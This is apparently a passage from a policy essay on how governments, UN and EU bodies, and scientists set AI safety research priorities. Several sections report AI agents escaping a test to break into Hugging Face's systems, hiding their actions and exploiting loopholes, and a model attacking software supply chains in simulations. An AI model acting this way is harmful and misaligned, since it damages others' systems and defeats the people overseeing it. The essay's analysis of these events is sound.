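Lutnick's announcement did not name loss of control. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. A rule that favours demonstrable risks is a reasonable way to avoid speculation, but it works against research on dangers that have not yet caused visible harm.

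Trump had won an election, so his officials had a democratic claim to change the centre's direction, and an institute that ignored them would have been less accountable. But a government that can redirect research after every election can't also promise scientists a stable programme. Britain's institute has so far kept a similar mission under both Conservative and Labour governments, though techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) noted that its change of name in 2025 came with a stronger focus on security risks.

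Some of the American technical work continued. In July 2026 the British and American bodies published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, and found that its cyber skills trailed those of the leading closed American models. But the centre's position was becoming less secure. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, reported that the Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. By August Congress was asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems.

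In September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in November, relying on two former officials who spoke anonymously, that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but while the centre publishes nothing, outsiders would have little chance of noticing if someone did.

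Others see an advantage in the arrangement, because staff who have the president's attention might get the centre more money and have more effect on policy. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. The argument is plausible, since the British institute's access to the prime minister is one of its strengths. The difference is that Burnham published the letter he received, so MPs and researchers could judge the advice for themselves.

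The House science committee voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 for a bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure.

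Committee approval is an early stage, and the bill lapses unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027. If it became law, it would mainly make the centre harder to abolish. Congress would still have to fund the centre each year, and a president could still put pressure on its staff.

### How priorities form in China

China's leaders do not face competitive elections, so the argument that governments answer to voters does not apply there. The other arguments do, because the Chinese state can fund research for years, draw on its intelligence agencies and make rules quickly.

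The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) made its international debut in Paris in February 2025, around the AI summit there. Its members include Tsinghua University, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, concluded in 2025 that the association's main role was to represent China in international discussions. It is therefore a poor equivalent of the UK institute, which employs its own researchers. The member institutions and the official documents that guide them are better indicators of what Chinese safety researchers will work on.

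The Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee called in July 2024 for a system to oversee AI safety, which gave ministries and laboratories a reason to work on the subject. Technical bodies under the government provide more detailed guidance. A national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later, with more emphasis on loss of control and open-source models. These documents are not research agendas like the Singapore one, but a laboratory that depends on public money has good reason to study the risks they name.

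Scientists have a say at several points. Research institutes and companies helped draft the framework's second version. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured the Politburo on AI at a study session led by Xi Jinping. Chinese researchers also help shape lists of research priorities abroad. The Shanghai laboratory's Zhou Bowen sat on the 2026 Singapore steering committee, and four of his colleagues and two CAICT staff were among the contributors. In all these settings scientists can propose and advise, but the party decides which proposals become policy. Because much of that discussion is private, outsiders can rarely tell whether officials adopted a priority because researchers persuaded them or chose researchers who already agreed.

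### The International Network

Governments have tried to coordinate their research through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. At their first meeting, in San Francisco that November, the members prioritized AI-generated content, risk assessment and the testing of foundation models, which are large models on which developers build other products.

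The first of these soon met political opposition in the US. The instructions that Knight reported four months later dropped the labelling of AI-generated content. Congress has shown more interest. On the day the House science committee approved the bill on the US centre, it also backed one directing NIST to support research on tracing the origin of digital content.

Members found it easier to agree on testing. In a joint exercise in July 2025, they worked on methods for testing AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guidance, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

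By February 2026 the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out "security" as well as "safety", a word the British and American governments had both removed from their institutes' names. Measurement is work the members can still do together, because a government worried about loss of control and one worried about Chinese competition can both use a reliable test of what an AI agent can do. But common methods do not settle which dangers to measure first, and each government makes that choice for itself.

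## Bodies that share control, and the dispute over who is represented

Under a third position, governments decide which questions they need answered, because they will have to act on the answers, and scientists answer them without interference. United Nations University (2025) recommended a similar approach for scientific consensus bodies, which should stay independent and avoid prescribing policy but produce findings that decision makers can apply directly. This division is hard to keep in practice, because people can influence the answer by framing the question narrowly or by softening the summary before they approve it.

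### The IPCC and CERN as models

The usual model for shared control is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its member governments agree on the outline of each assessment and nominate experts as authors. Scientists review the published research and draft the chapters, and outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then meet the authors and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, but the authors can refuse any wording that the chapters don't support.

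This gives the IPCC a legitimacy that few scientific bodies have, since a government that has approved a sentence can hardly dismiss it at the next climate negotiation. But approval takes time and makes the summaries somewhat less candid. Tony Oweke wrote in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. A cycle that began when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would end in late 2028 at the earliest. In 2014 one summary included figures that grouped countries' emissions by income until governments cut them. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer ministers read.

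In *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to keep governments involved without requiring unanimity. Under the plan's text, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), an Advisory Council could amend a report's wording by a two-thirds majority, and could approve the final version by the same majority if it failed to reach consensus. No single state could block a finding, so deleting one would take a two-thirds majority.

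Governments fund CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and scientists help direct it. Each member state sends two delegates to its council, one for the government and one for the country's scientists, and a committee of physicists advises on which experiments to run. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a CERN for AI in 2017, and the European Commission has since used the comparison. Sceptics think it fits AI badly. Physicists needed governments because no company would pay for a giant collider, whereas AI companies already own the largest computers and employ many of the best researchers. CERN also publishes its results and does no military work, but a laboratory studying AI-assisted cyberattacks would have to keep some findings secret. The model would better suit a more modest project, such as a shared computing centre for academic safety research.

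### How the UN Panel departs from the IPCC

The UN Panel works much faster than the IPCC and publishes its findings without approval from an assembly of governments. Its 40 experts serve for three years, publish a report every year and can issue short thematic briefs in between. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, but are not allowed to cover military uses or prescribe policy.

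Governments argued over how much influence over the Panel to keep. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says the bloc wanted a limited channel through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any such channel. Almost everyone wanted to protect the Panel from big technology companies, but four of its 40 members work primarily for large American ones.

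The negotiators also failed to agree on detailed operating rules. At the IPCC, the governments' plenary decides how to handle conflicts of interest, review drafts and settle disagreements. As Oweke explains, the UN Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write and apply these rules themselves.

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the Panel and the related intergovernmental talks a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", though two Americans sit on the Panel. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee over a possible conflict of interest. The vote gave the Panel a stronger claim to legitimacy than any self-appointed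 group of scientists has, but the United States, the government with the most power over leading AI developers, rejects the Panel.

Governments can still influence the Panel. They appoint its members and set its deadlines, and some help pay for its work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) named Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy, as its donors. It also said it was ready to take on new tasks from member states, so governments can frame some of its questions. The UN technology office coordinates the secretariat, with rapporteurs from several UN agencies. Three people from the UN's university help with editing and drafting, and they answer to the Panel on content.

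### What the first report contains

The members had about three months to write their preliminary report. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary* (2026) records Yoshua Bengio and his co-chair, the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa, describing the process to the General Assembly in June. The Panel chose seven themes, ranging from the science of AI to child safety, and set up a working group for each. Members picked their groups and could attend any other group's meetings. No member could veto the text, but each could record a dissent at the end, and none did. Ressa told governments to treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and warned that consensus had pulled the text towards the centre.

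At the same meeting, the European Union proposed nine topics for thematic briefs, including children, labour markets and cybersecurity. India wanted as much attention on AI's benefits for developing countries as on its risks. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, asked whether the Panel would make concrete recommendations. Bengio said no, because that would quickly politicise the Panel. Britain asked how the Panel would choose research questions over its three years.

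The report came out on 1 July, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The next annual report is for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

For research priorities, the most useful part is a list of subjects on which the Panel could not yet reach confident conclusions:

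- whether AI's productivity gains will spread to whole economies, and what will happen to jobs;
- how far AI helps terrorists and other non-state groups to use biological or chemical agents;
- the environmental cost of AI and the effects of its supply chain, from mining to data labelling;
- whether laws, standards and company policies on AI work;
- how AI affects individuals and, over time, society.

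Only the biological and chemical question on the UN list closely matches the technical priorities in the Singapore Consensus. The UN Panel, which includes economists, lawyers and doctors from every region, noticed different gaps than a group made up mostly of technical researchers did. It is uncertain whether the UN list will attract money, since the Panel has no research grants to give.

### A brief written in two months

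The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI tested how quickly the Panel could respond to events. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and the Panel published its analysis on 21 September. According to the Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* page, members drew on both companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. They concluded that greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and hide what they do. They declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and offered practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options rather than recommendations.

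No body with a line-by-line approval process could have done this in two months. The UN neither reviews nor approves the Panel's findings, according to the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). But the Panel gave up some scrutiny for this speed. It issued the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that briefs get a lighter scientific check than annual reports. The Panel also depended on evidence that the two companies and METR had chosen to publish.

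Events influenced the choice of subject more than governments did. In July the Panel had announced briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI governance, though it had left room for urgent issues. A panel that can react quickly will tend to study whatever has just gone wrong in public, and slow harms rarely produce a single incident that gets wide attention.

### The EU's two devices

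The European Union gives experts a narrower role with more legal force. Its 2024 AI Act provides for a scientific panel of experts on general-purpose AI, who are selected by the European Commission and must be independent of AI developers. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" explaining why. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer, test the model or require the company to reduce the risk.

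An alert is stronger than anything the UN Panel can issue, because it may lead to an investigation that a company can't refuse. But the experts can't start that investigation themselves. The Act allows the Commission to respond to an alert but doesn't require it to, so officials who fear a trade dispute or a court case could ignore one.

The second device is the Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the Act. The AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote successive drafts and took comments from nearly 1,000 participants before the Commission published the final text in July 2025. The Commission and the member states then had to judge whether it was adequate. Developers had their own workshops with the chairs, which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged access. Signing is voluntary.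 Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The code affects research by specifying which dangers companies should measure. Signatories with the most advanced models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first draft also included large-scale discrimination, but the final list of four does not. Companies that sign therefore have an ongoing need for better tests of loss of control and less reason to pay for better tests of bias.

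### Present harms and the people responsible

Many AI ethics scholars object to choices like that one. In 2023, as governments and companies were setting research priorities, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson wrote in a *Science* editorial that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions that build and use them. They also pointed out that companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products.

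Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traces the problem to the definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as designed by people to operate with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU restored the one about design in 2024. The UN Panel wrote that AI systems "perceive, learn and act" and mentioned neither designers nor objectives. Salvaggio argues that this directs attention to what a system can do and away from who built it that way. In his view, warnings about existential risk do the same, as does the industry's marketing, which benefits from those warnings.

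A definition does not decide what researchers study, but the brief on Hugging Face gave the objection a practical example. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argued that OpenAI's agents did what their developers had set them up to do. They wrote that harmful shortcuts become the logical route when developers give agents a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways to reach it and leave the rules weak. On this reading, the incident was a failure of security, oversight and corporate conduct, for which liability law already provides a remedy.

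Their argument affects which research should be funded. If the agents' goals were the problem, the money should go to alignment and monitoring, and much of that work will be done at AI companies or with their models. If the company's conduct was the problem, researchers should study why it skipped precautions, what incentives its managers faced and how courts could establish fault. No AI company has much reason to fund that research, and neither edition of the Singapore Consensus covers it.

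The Panel had already answered part of this. In its press release, it gave the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, without saying who was at fault, and treated the agents' goals as the graver concern. Its members also wrote that words such as "goal" and "cheat" described behaviour that follows from "deliberate corporate choices". They said liability raised hard questions about causation and what counts as reasonable care, which are good research topics for lawyers and economists.

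Technical safety research and the study of corporate conduct are both necessary. A court can make a company pay after an attack, but it cannot tell an engineer how to stop an agent looking for loopholes. Misaligned behaviour has now damaged real systems, so it is no longer a speculative worry. The critics have a stronger case about the balance between the two fields, because technical research is supported by institutes, funds and company laboratories, while the study of corporate conduct has very little support.

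Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden had already questioned the Panel's independence in July, in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). They complained that nobody had explained why frontier AI and catastrophic risk got so much space while the harms of existing systems were covered less thoroughly. They added that the Panel criticised companies for assessing their own models, then relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. They also wanted the Panel to publish each member's financial interests and the size of every donation.

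The complaint about balance is only partly fair, because the report has sections on jobs, human rights, children and the environment, and most of the gaps it lists concern society rather than the behaviour of advanced models. The complaint about method is harder to answer. Ressa told the General Assembly that members continually disclose conflicts of interest and that the Panel restricts access to its documents. Outsiders can't check either safeguard, and four members' employers have a commercial interest in the findings.

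### Whose languages and harms count

The first objection from the Global South is that many of its countries are left out. Kenya is the only African member of the International Network of institutes. The UN Panel's report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. At the June meeting, Costa Rica's delegate said that Latin America must not serve merely as a market, a source of data or a testing ground for other regions' technology.

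Who is missing from these bodies affects what counts as a safety problem. The Panel cites a 2025 study by Nigatu and colleagues of machine translation for healthcare in languages with little training data, including Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Translations rendered smallpox as syphilis and told a patient who had received intravenous antibiotics that the drugs were "intravenous insecticides". The Panel also reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in such languages than in English. Developers who test a model's safeguards only in English would miss both failures, and a team with no speakers of these languages is unlikely to think of checking for them.

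Most of the evidence on AI's effects also comes from rich, English-speaking countries. An evidence assessment can repeat this imbalance even when its authors come from around the world, because they can only review studies that someone has funded. Indonesia's delegate asked the Panel to work with researchers in the Global South and use more regional case studies. Ethiopia's delegate asked what methodological gaps the Panel had encountered.

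The UN Panel has the best answer to criticism about who attends. Its members come from 37 countries, and eight are from Africa, as many as from the United States, China, Germany, Canada and Britain together. They gave languages, including Tigrinya, a prominent place in the report. The organisers of the technical agendas have also broadened them. In 2026 Casper and Mindermann gave child safety and mental health their own policy areas in the Singapore text, so the charge that safety researchers ignore people whom AI is already hurting is weaker than it was in 2023. Neither area deals specifically with the languages that models handle poorly.

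Some critics think the UN has put too much weight on representation. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, noted that Panel members are unpaid and that experts in poorer countries may already be short of resources. It warned that representation requirements could therefore lower the quality of the research. Paying members would be a better remedy than narrowing the panel, since some safety questions require knowledge of local languages. Without Tigrinya speakers, for instance, researchers would find it hard to judge whether a model is safe in an Eritrean clinic.

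Governments of developing countries and AI ethics scholars also want different things, although people often group them together. The scholars want researchers to examine harm and hold companies to account. India wanted equal attention to opportunities, and China asked the Panel to promote the sharing of AI knowledge and open-source technology. A delegate who wins more access to foreign models does not necessarily help a worker at home who lost a job because of an algorithm's mistake. If governments frame the questions, people neglected by their own governments will still need someone else to raise their concerns.

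### The same people on several bodies

The scientific and mixed bodies broadly agree that testing is unreliable, that safeguards lag behind capabilities and that loss of control deserves urgent study. This agreement would be strong evidence if the bodies had reached it separately, but many of the same people and documents recur. Bengio alone has had these roles:

| Body | Bengio's role |
|---|---|
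| IDAIS | Co-convener of the first meeting, 2023 |
| International Report | Chair |
| EU Code of Practice | Chair of the working group on technical measures against systemic risks |
| Singapore Consensus | Member of the 2025 committee |
| Alignment Project | Expert adviser |
| UN Panel | Co-chair |

Bengio's institute, Mila, also helps to staff the International Report's secretariat and says several members of its community contributed to the UN report. In February 2026 Bengio discussed the International Report on a panel with Singapore's digital minister, the director of the UK institute and Alondra Nelson, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). With Nelson, the circle includes at least one prominent critic of the technical agenda.

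The documents also overlap. Ressa told the General Assembly that her panel had "relied upon the synthesis" of risks in the International Report, and the Singapore writers had started from the same report a year earlier. If Bengio's team overestimated a risk in 2025, the error could have passed into both later documents, and a minister who read all three would think three bodies had confirmed it.

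The overlap has innocent explanations. Few scientists have Bengio's standing with both governments and researchers, and basing one review on another saves months of work. Tucker and colleagues say the report's emphases resemble the research of the Panel's prominent members, but that they do not doubt those members' integrity. Different people also worked on each text. The 40 UN members could have recorded a dissent about loss of control, and none did. This is some evidence that they agreed, although an economist or a doctor with three months to finish a report may well defer to a Turing Award winner on how AI agents behave.

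The agreement is therefore better evidence that the claims survived several rounds of criticism than that several groups discovered them independently. Counting the experiments is a better way to judge independent confirmation than counting the reports. The UK institute found that GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains in simulations, and METR investigated the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The two teams used different evidence, and their results don't depend on who chaired the panels. Their work supports the concern about agents acting without authorisation.
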